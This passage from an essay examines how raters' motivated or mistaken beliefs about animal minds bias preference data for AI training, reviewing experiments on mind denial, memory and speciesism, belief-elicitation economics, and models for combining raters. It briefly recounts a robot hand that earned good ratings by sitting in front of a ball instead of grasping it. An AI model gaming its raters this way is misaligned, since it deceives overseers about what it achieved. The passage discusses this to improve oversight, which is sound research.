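| Participants | Whose mind | After a hint in favour of mind | After a hint against mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 meat-eaters | Pigs | 0.10 short | 0.20 too far |
| 400 vegetarians and vegans | Pigs | 0.12 short | 0.14 too far |
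| 406 meat-eaters, who also judged the hints' accuracy | Pigs | 0.21 short | No detectable error |
| 610 meat-eaters | Pigs or dogs | 0.10 to 0.14 short | Between no detectable error and 0.07 too far |
| 600 adults, split between two targets | An invented animal | 0.19 short | 0.34 too far |
| | An invented human group | No detectable error | 0.18 too far |

The shortfall after favourable hints appears whenever the target is an animal. The overshoot after unfavourable hints is missing from the third study and half of the fourth, although Leach and colleagues describe both errors as the general pattern.

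People who react too weakly to positive evidence and too strongly to negative evidence can become more sceptical even when the evidence is balanced. Someone at 60 who trusts the hints should expect a positive one 53% of the time and a negative one 47% of the time. The correct response is to move to 75 after a positive hint and 43 after a negative one. Weighted by those chances, the two average 60, so hints should not change the belief on average. If the person instead moved to 70 or 35, to use invented numbers, the average would be about 54, and the person would on average become more sceptical about pigs even though the evidence didn't favour scepticism.

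### Can distrust explain the asymmetry?

In four of the five studies, Leach and colleagues chose each hint at random with equal chances, whatever was true of pigs, because each capacity covered several behaviours for which the evidence was mixed. "Tool use", for example, included learning how mirrors work, which pigs can do, and reaching for food with sticks, which nobody seems to have seen them do. A participant who knew something about pigs might reasonably have stopped believing that two hints in three were right.

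Distrust of all hints would make people change their beliefs too little in both directions, so it would not make them go too far after unfavourable hints about pigs. Distrust would produce the asymmetry only if participants distrusted the favourable hints in particular. Participants in the third study in the table rated the accuracy of the hints, and they trusted the favourable ones more, at 74% on average against 66% for the unfavourable ones.

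Leach and colleagues then recalculated each benchmark using the participant's own trust in the hints. Someone who starts at 60 and thinks that 75% of favourable hints are accurate should move to 82 instead of 75. With these benchmarks, the shortfall grew to 0.36 standard deviations, and participants still did not overshoot after unfavourable hints. Distrust therefore cannot explain why people responded too weakly to favourable hints about pigs. Having to judge each hint may have made them more careful with unfavourable ones, but nobody has tested that.

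In the fourth study, participants judged statements about pigs or dogs, half describing real research and half describing fabricated findings. This time the hints were right two times in three, as promised. The shortfall appeared again, so the random hints used earlier had not caused it.

Other features of the design leave more doubt. Participants gave their second ratings only after seeing all 16 hints, so someone who had forgotten a hint would look like someone who had given it too little weight. Priors also tended to be high, which left more room to move down than up. Across all the capacities, the gap between responses to favourable and unfavourable hints was 0.30 for meat-eaters and 0.26 for vegetarians and vegans. When Leach and colleagues kept only the capacities with an average prior below 50, the gap was 0.11. A gap remained, but much of the original one came from capacities that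 people already thought pigs had.

The benchmark also takes each person's prior as given. The design can therefore show that somebody updated badly, but not that they ended up with too low an opinion of pigs. Suppose everything known about pigs before the experiment justified a belief of 40 in some capacity, and a participant started at 60. A positive hint raises the justified belief to 57 and the participant's own benchmark to 75. A participant who answers 65 is 10 points below their benchmark but 8 points above the belief the evidence supports. The paper's subtitle, *Evidence that people are too sceptical about animal sentience*, goes further than this design allows.

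The updating results also fit poorly with the meat paradox. Vegetarians and vegans had higher priors than meat-eaters (68 against 62 on average) but responded to the hints in much the same lopsided way, and the pattern held for dogs as well as pigs. Leach and colleagues suggest that it is a cultural remnant of the old assumption that animals have no minds. Part of the error isn't specific to animals, since participants also updated too far after unfavourable hints about an invented human group. If this is a bias, raters share it regardless of diet, so recruiting more vegetarians would not correct it.

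### What people remember about pets and food animals

A memory test has an unusually clear standard of accuracy, because the experimenter knows what the participant read. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) used memory tests in nine experiments with 3,162 people, reported in *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* In the basic version, participants read a short article about an animal, with eight statements suggesting it has a mind (for example, it can use a stick to fish out food) and eight suggesting it lacks one (for example, it cannot recognise itself in a mirror). After a two-minute distraction, they wrote down everything they could remember.

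Someone with an unbiased memory of the article would recall equal amounts of evidence for mind and for mindlessness. Meat-eaters recalled about equal amounts for food animals (a difference of only 2%), but 15% more evidence of mind than of mindlessness for companion animals (d = 0.31). Vegetarians and vegans were biased in favor of both kinds of animal, recalling 19% more evidence of mind (d = 0.37).

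Dogs and pigs differ in more than their use, so Leach and colleagues also tested the effect of use alone. Meat-eaters remembered more evidence of mind for pigs in a sanctuary than for pigs in a slaughterhouse. The researchers then described an invented animal, the trablan, to different groups as a pet, as wild or as hunted for food. People recalled more evidence of mind when the trablan was a pet than when it was wild. They may have recalled less when it was hunted for food than when it was wild, but the difference was too small to be sure. Among 1,000 British meat-eaters, the pattern was the same whether they learned how people used trablans before or after reading the article. The use therefore evidently affected what they later retrieved or chose to report, rather than what they paid attention to while reading.

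A week later, when shown old and new statements together, meat-eaters were now more inclined to think they had seen the ones suggesting that the animal lacked a mind. Vegetarians and vegans were no longer more inclined to think they had seen the ones suggesting that it had a mind, although what they recalled in their own words credited the animal with as much of a mind as before. A rater who read a balanced article about pigs last week may therefore remember it as less balanced than it was.

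Leach and colleagues also tested whether memory changes belief. They showed people statements about an animal one at a time and told them which to remember and which to forget. One group had to remember mainly evidence of mind, and the other mainly evidence of mindlessness. The first group then credited the animal with more mind (d = 0.48 across three experiments), although both groups had read equal amounts of each kind of evidence.

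The same instructions made no detectable difference to how wrong people thought it was to harm or eat the animal (d = 0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.19). Under the simple equation r = v × b, raising a belief should raise any rating that depends on it, and the correlation of 0.83 across 32 animals suggests the same. Perhaps moral concern depends on only some of these beliefs, such as those about pain, and little on others, such as whether a pig can use a stick. Or perhaps people's views on eating pigs were too settled for a few minutes of reading to change. In either case, the strong correlation is not evidence that correcting a rater's beliefs about minds would change their moral ratings.

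### Avoiding evidence about pigs

Raters may lack some evidence about animals' minds because they avoid it. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people who are attached to meat avoid learning about the minds of the animals they eat. Among 311 British meat-eaters, those more committed to eating meat agreed more strongly with statements such as "I would rather not know about food-animals' sentience" (correlation 0.26).

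In two further studies, 429 meat-eaters said how much they would like to read various articles. Those one standard deviation more committed to meat were 0.15 standard deviations less interested in articles about clever pigs. There was no such link for articles about clever dogs or about unintelligent pigs. The selectiveness matters more than the avoidance, because someone who skips only the reports of clever pigs sees a one-sided sample and will end up underestimating pigs even if they weigh every article they read correctly. Skipping all news about pigs would leave a person uninformed but give them no reason to revise their estimate of pigs' intelligence up or down.

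In the last two studies, 707 people browsed a mock website while pop-up windows told them about animals' abilities. Those more committed to eating meat closed the windows about pigs, cows and chickens sooner, but not the ones about dogs, cats and horses. They were not detectably less likely to click for more information, though few people clicked at all.

These are all correlations, because researchers didn't assign participants their attachment to meat. People who already think little of pigs might both enjoy pork more and find articles about pigs dull. The effects are also modest. Overall, participants preferred reading about intelligent animals over unintelligent ones, and Leach and colleagues stress that even committed meat-eaters were somewhat open to information about food animals' minds.

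### Pets and lonely owners

Some scientists worry more about anthropomorphism, which here means crediting an animal with more of a mind than it has. The tendency is real, since people readily see intentions even in moving geometric shapes. It may be strongest with animals that keep people company. Leach and colleagues cite experiments by Epley and others (2008), and a replication by Bartz and others (2016), in which people whose need for human company was unmet credited pets with more of a mind.

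Loneliness gives people a motive to see dogs as thoughtful, just as wanting to eat meat gives them a motive to see sheep as dull. Neither motive is evidence about the animal. But a difference between lonely people's ratings and other people's doesn't show which are more accurate. Lonely owners may be exaggerating, or they may spend more time watching their pets and notice things that others miss.

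The memory experiments give firmer evidence of an error, since people remembered an article about pets as more favourable than it was. But they may have been wrong only about the article. If it had understated what dogs can do, their memory of it might be closer to the truth.

Pets may also influence what people believe about other animals. Participants in Kisley's surveys often said their beliefs about animal emotions came partly from interacting directly with pets. More educated participants attributed less emotion to animals, which could mean that education corrects anthropomorphism or that it teaches people to discount real feelings. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

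A sentence about an animal's use changes ratings of its mind by roughly a fifth of the gap between dogs and pigs. In the updating studies, meat-eaters gave dogs an average of 5.64 out of 7 for mental capacities and pigs 4.96, a gap of 0.78 standard deviations. When the 1,000 British meat-eaters rated trablans, describing the animal as a pet instead of as food raised its mind rating by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the smaller memory experiments found no detectable difference. The slaughter description lowered ratings by about the same amount in standard deviations. Years of living with dogs and eating pigs could account for much of the rest of the gap, and so could a real difference between the species.

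Overestimating dogs and underestimating pigs may cancel out in an average across species, but not in a comparison between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both animals should be rated 5, but raters give dogs 5.3 and pigs 4.7. The average is still 5, but the ratings now differ by 0.6 when they should be equal. A preference learner choosing between helping dogs and helping pigs would rely on that false difference.

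### The distortions compared

In the table, a contrast is a difference between two conditions or groups, and a level is a distance from a fixed standard. That standard is either an article or a rule for updating beliefs, never the animal's actual capacity. None of the participants rated chatbot answers, so the sizes of these contrasts and levels may not carry over to AI training data.

| Distortion | Direction | Size | Which raters show it | Contrast or level |
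|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that an animal is bound for slaughter, in Jacobs and colleagues | Less mind | d = 0.30, or 0.15 points out of 7 | American meat-eaters | Contrast between two descriptions |
| Expecting to eat meat soon, in Bastian and colleagues | Less mind | Lower on average; not part of the replication | Meat-eaters | Contrast between two expected snacks |
| Lopsided updating, in Leach and colleagues | Less mind | 0.10 to 0.21 standard deviations short after favourable hints; up to 0.34 too far after unfavourable ones | Meat-eaters, vegetarians and vegans | Level, relative to each person's own prior |
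| Generous recall about pets, in Leach and colleagues | More mind | 15% more evidence of mind (d = 0.31) | Meat-eaters | Level, relative to the article |
| Generous recall about pets and food animals, in Leach and colleagues | More mind | 19% more evidence of mind (d = 0.37) | Vegetarians and vegans | Level, relative to the article |
| Drift in recognition after a week, in Leach and colleagues | Less mind | 0.23 standard deviations | Meat-eaters, vegetarians and vegans | Contrast between two times |
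| Avoiding evidence about food animals, in Leach and colleagues | Probably less mind; the studies measured avoidance, not belief | Correlation of 0.26; standardised effects of 0.15 and 0.17 | People more committed to eating meat | Contrast between people |
| Loneliness, in the experiments by Epley, Bartz and others | More mind for pets | Direction only | People who lack company | Contrast between people or situations |

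## Separating what raters believe about animals from how much they care

Two raters score how much it would be worth to spare farmed prawns a painful injury, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as sparing people the same injury). Both answer 0.2. The first rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that prawns feel pain, but would give their pain full weight if they do. The second is certain that prawns feel pain, but gives it a weight of 0.2. In the equation r = v × b, where r is the rating, v is the weight given to prawns' pain and b is the probability that they feel it, the first rater's score is 1 × 0.2 and the second's is 0.2 × 1.

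Suppose both raters then read the same review of the evidence and settle on a probability of 80%. The doubtful rater's score rises to 0.8. The unconcerned rater's score falls to 0.16, because this rater had previously put the probability above 80%. A preference learner trained only on the original scores could not have predicted that the two raters' scores would diverge.

More questions of the same kind would not have distinguished the two raters. If stunning prawns before slaughter costs an amount c on the same scale, the doubtful rater supports it when 1 × 0.2 is greater than c and the unconcerned rater when 0.2 × 1 is greater than c, so both support it whenever c is below 0.2. A learner can ignore the difference between them if it only has to predict their answers while their beliefs stay the same, but not if it is meant to correct mistakes about prawns.

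### Why choices reveal only the product

Economists have known a general version of this problem since the 1950s and 1960s. In the theory of subjective expected utility, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability, gives each option a utility in each state, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted total. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows why the choices do not reveal the probabilities. Let μ(s) be the person's probability for state s and u(f, s) the utility of option f in that state. Let ν(s) be any other set of probabilities, with none equal to zero. Then:

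1. The person values option f at V(f) = Σ μ(s) × u(f, s), summing over the states.
2. Define new utilities u′(f, s) = [μ(s) / ν(s)] × u(f, s).
3. Then Σ ν(s) × u′(f, s) = Σ μ(s) × u(f, s) = V(f), because ν(s) cancels.

Every option keeps its value, so the new beliefs and utilities predict the same choices as the old ones. The doubtful rater, for example, behaves just like someone who is 80% sure that prawns feel pain, but whose utilities are a quarter as large if prawns feel pain and four times as large if they don't.

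The usual solution is to assume that utility does not vary with the state of the world. Tsakas shows how this assumption can mislead, using the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money far more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same choice implies that she thinks he has only a 10% chance of recovering.

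For ratings about animals, the assumption that value doesn't vary with the state is false. Stunning a prawn benefits it only if it can feel, so the value of stunning depends on the state, which here is whether the prawn can feel. A learner that assumed otherwise would treat the rater's belief about prawn pain as having no effect on the rating.

### Asking raters what they believe

The obvious remedy is to ask raters for a probability as well as a score, and divide the score by the probability. For prawns, the doubtful rater's weight would be 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 and the unconcerned rater's 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. Tsakas cites a similar study of contraception by Delavande (2008), which combined women's stated probabilities of becoming pregnant with their choices of method to infer how much they valued each outcome.

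Dividing by the stated belief magnifies errors when that belief is small. If the doubtful rater says 10% instead of 20%, the inferred weight doubles to 2. If the unconcerned rater says 90% instead of 100%, the weight rises only from 0.2 to 0.22. The estimates of concern are therefore least reliable for the animals whose feelings people doubt most, such as prawns and insects.

Raters may also misreport their beliefs. Someone who eats prawns might understate how likely they think it is that prawns suffer, and an animal welfare campaigner might overstate it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) discusses the same problem with elections. Democrats and Republicans report very different probabilities that a given candidate will win, which may be because their beliefs differ or because they hold similar beliefs and exaggerate.

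Economists often pay people for accuracy to discourage exaggeration. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a person states a probability and receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between that probability and the outcome. Someone who doesn't mind risk and values money equally in every state does best by reporting their true belief. But the woman in the insurance example values money more if she recovers. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, calculates that she would report a 90% chance of recovery while believing the chance is 10%, because that report pays her more if she recovers.

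Prawns are an easier case in this respect, because a rater may hate the thought that prawns suffer and still find an extra dollar equally useful whether or not they do. Tsakas points out that such a dislike doesn't interfere with eliciting beliefs as long as it is separate from the value of the money. But a scoring rule can pay raters only once somebody finds out the truth, and nobody can establish by the end of an experiment whether prawns feel pain.

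Tsakas (2021) proposes a simple check for misreporting. The experimenter needs an action that makes the predicted event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. After stating a probability, the person chooses between two coin tosses. One gives them both a prize and the donation, or neither, and the other gives them exactly one of the two. Somebody who values the prize more if the candidate wins will want the two together, and the same preference leads them to overstate the candidate's chances under the scoring rule. Choosing "both or neither" therefore shows that the probability they reported was too high, and choosing "one or the other" shows that it was too low. The check could work for a question such as whether a flock will be lame next month, because an experimenter can change the chance of lameness by paying for better litter. It could not work for whether prawns feel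 pain, because no donation can make that more likely.

### Identifying a belief through a proxy

Tsakas's later work recovers the belief itself by asking about a different event, called a proxy. Once the person knows the state they care about, they must not care how the proxy turns out. They must know the proxy's overall probability and think that the proxy is related to the state. Some outcome of the proxy, or hearing nothing about it, must also leave their original belief unchanged.

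In the example of the paralysed man, the proxy is a clinical trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo, each with a probability of 50%. The experimenter asks his wife two questions. If he recovers, how likely is it that he got the drug? And if he doesn't? Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 50%, so if λ is her probability that he recovers,

0.80 × λ + 0.40 × (1 − λ) = 0.50

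and λ is 0.25. This figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. To get her belief without it, take the cases in which he receives the placebo. He recovers on the placebo with a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the placebo has a probability of 0.50, so she gives him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. At no point does the calculation use the value she places on money or on his health.

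The result is sensitive to small errors. If she had said 75% instead of 80%, the same steps would give 14%, and if she had said 45% instead of 40%, they would give about 6%. Such errors are likely because people departed from Bayes' rule in the experiments with hints about pigs. Tsakas suggests that separate data on how people update could correct for this.

Nobody appears to have used a proxy to study beliefs about animals, but an experiment on lameness could work as follows. A farmer tosses a coin to decide whether a flock gets better litter. Raters estimate the chance that the flock got the better litter, once assuming that most of the hens are lame and once assuming that most are sound. A vet then inspects the hens, and the experimenter pays each rater based on the estimate that matches the vet's finding. This would recover what raters believe about lameness in the flock, even if some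 of them had reasons to want the hens to look healthy.

Paying raters for right answers would not reveal what they believe about how much lame hens suffer, because the experimenter would have to know the right answer, and no inspection shows how a hen feels. Researchers could still ask proxy questions without paying for right answers. For example, they could tell a rater that a statement about prawn pain is equally likely to come from real research or from an invented study, then ask which source is likelier if prawns do feel pain and which is likelier if they don't. A rater who wanted to hide a belief would find it harder to see which answer to give, but an honest rater could just be asked directly.

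### Telling people what an animal can feel

Psychologists have told participants what the animals can think and feel, to hold those beliefs constant and see what preferences remain.

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) report six studies of this kind in *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed their checks. The first study used the dilemma about a human, a chimpanzee and one dose of medicine that Jotautaitė and colleagues later put to language models. Participants read that some humans and some chimpanzees had "lower mental capacity", with no self-awareness, planning or complex feelings such as grief, and that others had "higher mental capacity", with some capacity for all three. A human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same capacities, and all the humans and chimpanzees could feel pain equally. In the second study, participants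 also imagined chimpanzees that future technology had given minds at or above the normal human level.

In the third study, participants chose between humans and either monkeys or invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. One group read that Atlans typically had minds as advanced as ours, and another read that they typically had minds like a monkey's. In both versions, some individual Atlans were exceptions. This let the researchers test whether people judge an individual by what is normal for its species.

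| Who needed help | Chose the human | No preference | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, both lower capacity | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human and chimpanzee, both higher capacity | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Lower-capacity human, higher-capacity chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human and chimpanzee, equal capacities up to above-human level | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human and a chimpanzee with the more advanced mind, up to above-human level | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
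| Human and Atlan, typical Atlans advanced | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Human and Atlan, typical Atlans basic | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Human and monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

The last three rows average four pairings of more and less advanced individuals. The mental capacity typical of the Atlans' species made no detectable difference, which counts against the theory that people favour humans because humans typically have advanced minds. But people favoured humans over monkeys much more than over Atlans. In the sixth study, Caviola and colleagues repeated this comparison and also asked participants to rate typical members of each species. Atlans and monkeys received similar scores for mental capacity (43 and 40, where a typical human is 100) and for similarity to humans, but 57% of participants were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, while only 35% were willing to harm an Atlan.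 This is some of the best evidence that v varies with the kind of being, because the study measured what participants believed about the two species in addition to describing them.

Capacities also mattered. When both patients were chimpanzees, 48% of participants in the first study saved the one with the higher capacity and hardly anyone saved the other, although both were equally able to feel pain. When both were human, 32% saved the one with the higher capacity. A belief about intelligence evidently affects how much weight people give to an animal, even when it does not affect how much pain they think the animal feels. This complicates the simple equation, because correcting a rater's opinion of how clever pigs are could change v as well as b. However, the memory experiments by Leach and colleagues detected no effect of such a change on moral judgments.

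### Weights that depend on who is choosing

How much weight a person gives an animal may also depend on who has to act. In the fourth study by Caviola and colleagues, people and chimpanzees with similar abilities were trapped without food, and one rescuer could feed only one group. 79% of participants said a human rescuer should feed the humans, but only 40% said a chimpanzee rescuer should. The other 60% said the chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

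The fifth study used three species with equally advanced minds: humans, Atlans and another invented species, the Bredlans. About 48% of participants thought a human should save a human before a Bredlan. Only 18% thought an Atlan should save the human first, and 72% thought an Atlan should flip a coin.

A preference learner is usually trained only on what human raters would choose themselves, so it learns the weights they consider right for a human. Some raters might want a non-human rescuer to be more even-handed, or they might think an AI system should side with the people who built it. Caviola and colleagues did not include an AI rescuer, so their results do not show which view raters hold.

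### Children and adults

If v is partly separate from belief, it might also change with age. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) compared children aged 6 to 10 with adults in the United States (122 participants) and Spain (185 participants) in *Becoming Speciesist*. Participants heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel emotions and physical pain equally. Two boats were sinking, and the participant could save one or say that they couldn't decide. The researchers scored choosing the person as −1, indecision as 0 and choosing the monkey as 1.

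| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Children favoured the person less than adults did in all three comparisons, in both countries. Some of the gap could come from children answering more haphazardly, which would pull their averages towards zero, but that can't explain the last row, where the children clearly preferred the monkey.

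The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, which gives evidence about the size of the weight as well as its direction. When everyone was less clever, the adults' average rose from −0.56 with one monkey to 0.01 with five, so about as many adults chose the monkeys as the person. A typical adult in this sample would be giving a monkey about a fifth of a person's weight if people added up lives in proportion to their number, but they do not seem to. The adults' average was only 0.53 when the choice was between one clever person and five less clever people. Children and adults also did not clearly differ in any choice between one person and five monkeys, which Caviola and colleagues say is hard to interpret.

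### When participants do not accept the description

All of these results depend on participants believing what they read. In the first study of *Humans first*, 41 of the 296 people recruited rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities at least 5 points out of 100 lower than those of the matching humans, just after reading that the two were the same. Caviola and colleagues excluded these 41 people from the main analysis, but found the same pattern when they included them. The pattern also held when they excluded people who rated the chimpanzees' capacity for suffering lower than the humans'.

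These checks are useful but limited. A participant who moves two sliders to the same position may believe that the two minds are equal, or may only be repeating the text. The checks in the 2025 study show that the children and adults understood the story about the snow, which is even weaker evidence that they pictured a monkey suffering just as a person does. If children take such stories more literally than adults do, part of the difference between the two groups comes from b. Caviola and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children and adults attributed similar levels of sentience to humans and animals, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

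Slight disbelief can also have a large effect when only one individual can be saved. Someone who gives human and chimpanzee welfare equal weight, but suspects that the chimpanzee feels 1% less, has a reason to save the human every time. The percentages in the table therefore do not measure how much more people value a human. Choices in which the chimpanzee has the advantage are a harder test, because slight disbelief would not reverse them. More than half of participants still chose the human over a chimpanzee with a more advanced mind. But the chimpanzee's advantage was in thinking and complex feeling, with pain held equal, so someone who cares mainly about pain would have little reason to choose the chimpanzee.

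A better test would treat acceptance as a matter of degree. Researchers could present the description at several strengths, privately measure what each participant came to believe, and see how choices changed with belief. If people with the same measured beliefs still favoured the human to different extents, v would be the more likely explanation. The experiments so far indicate that belief about mental capacity does not account for all of the priority people give to humans, but they do not provide a numerical weight for chimpanzees, let alone prawns.

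### Recovering values from known beliefs

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out what a learner can infer about its raters' values when it knows what they believe. The paper starts from a well-known failure in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of it, and sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that took those ratings at face value would learn to put the hand in front of the ball, but one that knew the raters thought they were seeing a grasp would learn that they valued grasping.

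In the theory, a rater cares about a set of features and gives each a value per unit. The rating is the total of each feature's value multiplied by the amount the rater believes is present. The true worth of the outcome, by the rater's own standards, is the same total calculated with the amounts actually present.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater scores two ways of keeping hens based on eggs and suffering. The rater expects the first to produce 3 units of eggs and 1 of suffering, and the second to produce 2 units of eggs and no suffering, and scores both at 2. From the second score, a unit of eggs is worth 1. The eggs in the first are therefore worth 3, so the unit of suffering must be worth −1 for the total to be 2.

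Suppose that the first way really causes 4 units of suffering. By the rater's own values it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the second way is clearly better. A learner that wrongly assumed the rater knew about all 4 units would solve 3 + 4x = 2 and put the value of a unit of suffering at −0.25. It would conclude that the rater cared a quarter as much about hens as they really did, when the rater just didn't know how much the hens suffered.

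Even a learner with an exact model of the rater's beliefs may not recover all of the rater's values. Lang and Forré describe a person who reviews code and never notices a security flaw in any of the examples. The feedback then fits any value for security flaws, including a positive one, so the learner might reward them. In general, the values remain ambiguous if they could be changed in a way that alters the true worth of some outcome but leaves all the feedback the same. The ambiguity disappears if the features the rater believes are present vary enough from case to case to cover the combinations that can really occur.

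A rater who is sure that prawns feel nothing is like the code reviewer. Since b is zero in every question about prawns, we cannot tell from the scores how much weight this rater would give to prawn pain if it existed. Similarly, if every answer that seems kinder to hens also seems preachier by the same amount, we can learn only the combined value of kindness and preachiness from the ratings.

Lang and Forré show that one more example can make the inference possible. If the reviewer notices the flaw in a single new piece of code, the learner can find out how much the reviewer dislikes it, even though the reviewer still misses it elsewhere. For animals, a learner might look for a case in which the same rater does recognise pain, such as an injured dog. That works only if the rater gives a unit of pain the same weight in a dog as in a prawn, but the experiments with monkeys and Atlans suggest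 that people don't treat different kinds of beings alike. If dog pain and prawn pain are separate features, the learner can't infer how much the rater cares about the prawn's pain from their rating of the dog. A learner could assume a fixed ratio between the two weights, and Lang and Forré's mathematics allows such prior knowledge, but the ratio would then come from the developer, not the ratings.

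The theory makes strong assumptions. At least in the main analysis, it treats the rater's evaluations as numbers without error. It also assumes that we know what the rater believes and how outcomes map onto the features. For a hen, knowing that mapping includes knowing how much she suffers, which ratings can't establish for separate reasons. Lang and Forré relax the need for an exact model of the rater's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if no ambiguity remains within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. A model that had absorbed common misconceptions about hens might predict raters' beliefs well but give poor estimates of what the hens feel.

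### When low concern causes the low belief

The methods so far treat belief and concern as separate inputs. The experiments on mind denial suggest that some people doubt that an animal has a mind because they would rather not care about the animal. Their belief in its mind and the weight they give its welfare then decrease together, so calculations that treat the two as independent give wrong results.

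Take two more invented raters of prawns. One has a weight of 1 and a belief of 80%, and gives a score of 0.8. The other has a weight of 0.25, has persuaded themselves to lower their belief to 20%, and gives a score of 0.05. The average score is 0.425 and the average belief is 50%. Dividing the average score by the average belief gives an average weight of 0.85, but the true average weight is 0.625. If the learner then corrects everyone's belief to 80%, it predicts an average score of 0.68. With their weights unchanged, the two raters would actually give 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. The error arises because the people whose beliefs need the most correction also care the least.

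Working with each rater separately solves the arithmetic problem but leaves a harder one, because a rater's weight may change when their belief is corrected. Suppose a learner knows that the second rater has a weight of 0.25 and a belief of 20%. Correcting the belief to 80% raises the score from 0.05 to 0.2, assuming the weight stays the same. But if this rater mainly wants to keep eating prawns with a clear conscience, they might accept the evidence and cut the weight to about 0.06, which brings the score back to 0.05. In that case, both the belief and the weight served to justify eating prawns, and the 0.25 didn't reflect a stable view of how much prawn pain matters.

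Better elicitation would not detect this. Tsakas's proxies can distinguish beliefs people hold from those they only profess, so they would confirm that the second rater sincerely puts the probability at 20%, but not show why. Telling participants what an animal can feel may not help either, because the people most affected by motive may refuse to accept it. Caviola and colleagues note that rating chimpanzees lower after learning of their equal capacities can be motivated reasoning, and they excluded the 41 people who did so in order to study preferences without it. A developer can't drop such raters so easily, since their scores are part of the data.

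A single score of 0.05 doesn't show whether low belief caused low concern or the reverse, and the difference matters for what a developer should do. If low belief caused the low concern, better information might raise both, and a correction that changed only b would be too small. If low concern caused the low belief, the same correction might predict a change in attitude that never happens. It would help to measure belief and weight separately, give people evidence they have no motive to resist, and measure both again some weeks later.

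## Combining many imperfect raters to estimate a hidden quantity

Suppose a developer follows Coyne's advice to ask about facts separately from values, and asks several people whether a hen in a video is in pain. Their answers should then depend less on how much they care about hens, but they will still disagree, and nobody can look up the right answer. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for doctors who disagree about patients. Their models use the pattern of agreement among raters to estimate both the right answer and how often each rater is wrong.

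### Two yes answers and a no

Ana, Ben and Cleo are invented raters of equal skill. Each says yes for 70% of the hens that are in pain (the detection rate) and for 10% of the hens that are not (the false-alarm rate). Before anyone answers, the hen has a 50% chance of being in pain. Ana and Ben say yes and Cleo says no. The probability of getting these three answers is

- 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the hen is in pain
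- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if she is not

so the probability that she is in pain is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.009) = 0.94.

A majority vote would also give "in pain", but it counts a yes and a no equally. With these raters, a yes multiplies the odds of pain by 7 (0.7 / 0.1), while a no only divides them by 3 (0.9 / 0.3). A hen with one yes and two nos therefore still has a 44% chance of being in pain.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if Ana's and Ben's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that Ben always gives the same answer as Ana. His yes then adds no information, and the two products become 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of pain falls from 0.94 to 0.70, even though the developer sees the same three answers.

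### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

In practice, the developer doesn't know the 70% and the 10% in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the answers alone. They applied their model to five anaesthetists' judgements of the same patients' fitness for surgery. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes current software that fits the model to ratings by anaesthetists and dentists.

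The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true state. This invented rater recognises severe pain fairly well but usually overlooks mild pain:

| True state of the hen | Says "none" | Says "mild" | Says "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Mild pain | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Severe pain | 5% | 25% | 70% |

If we knew each rater's error rates, we could work out which hens were probably in pain, but to count a rater's errors we need to know which hens were in pain. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating the error rates and estimating which hens were probably in pain until the estimates barely change.

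*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives real counts small enough to follow by hand. Three radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. One round of the algorithm on these counts goes as follows.

1. **Starting guess.** Treat the majority as right. At least two readers saw thickening in 76 men, or 4.5%. Reader 1 had missed 11 of the 76, a miss rate of 14.5%, and had raised a false alarm for 23 of the other 1,616, or 1.4%. The same counts give miss rates of 25% and 15.8% for readers 2 and 3, and false-alarm rates of 3.7% and 1.3%.
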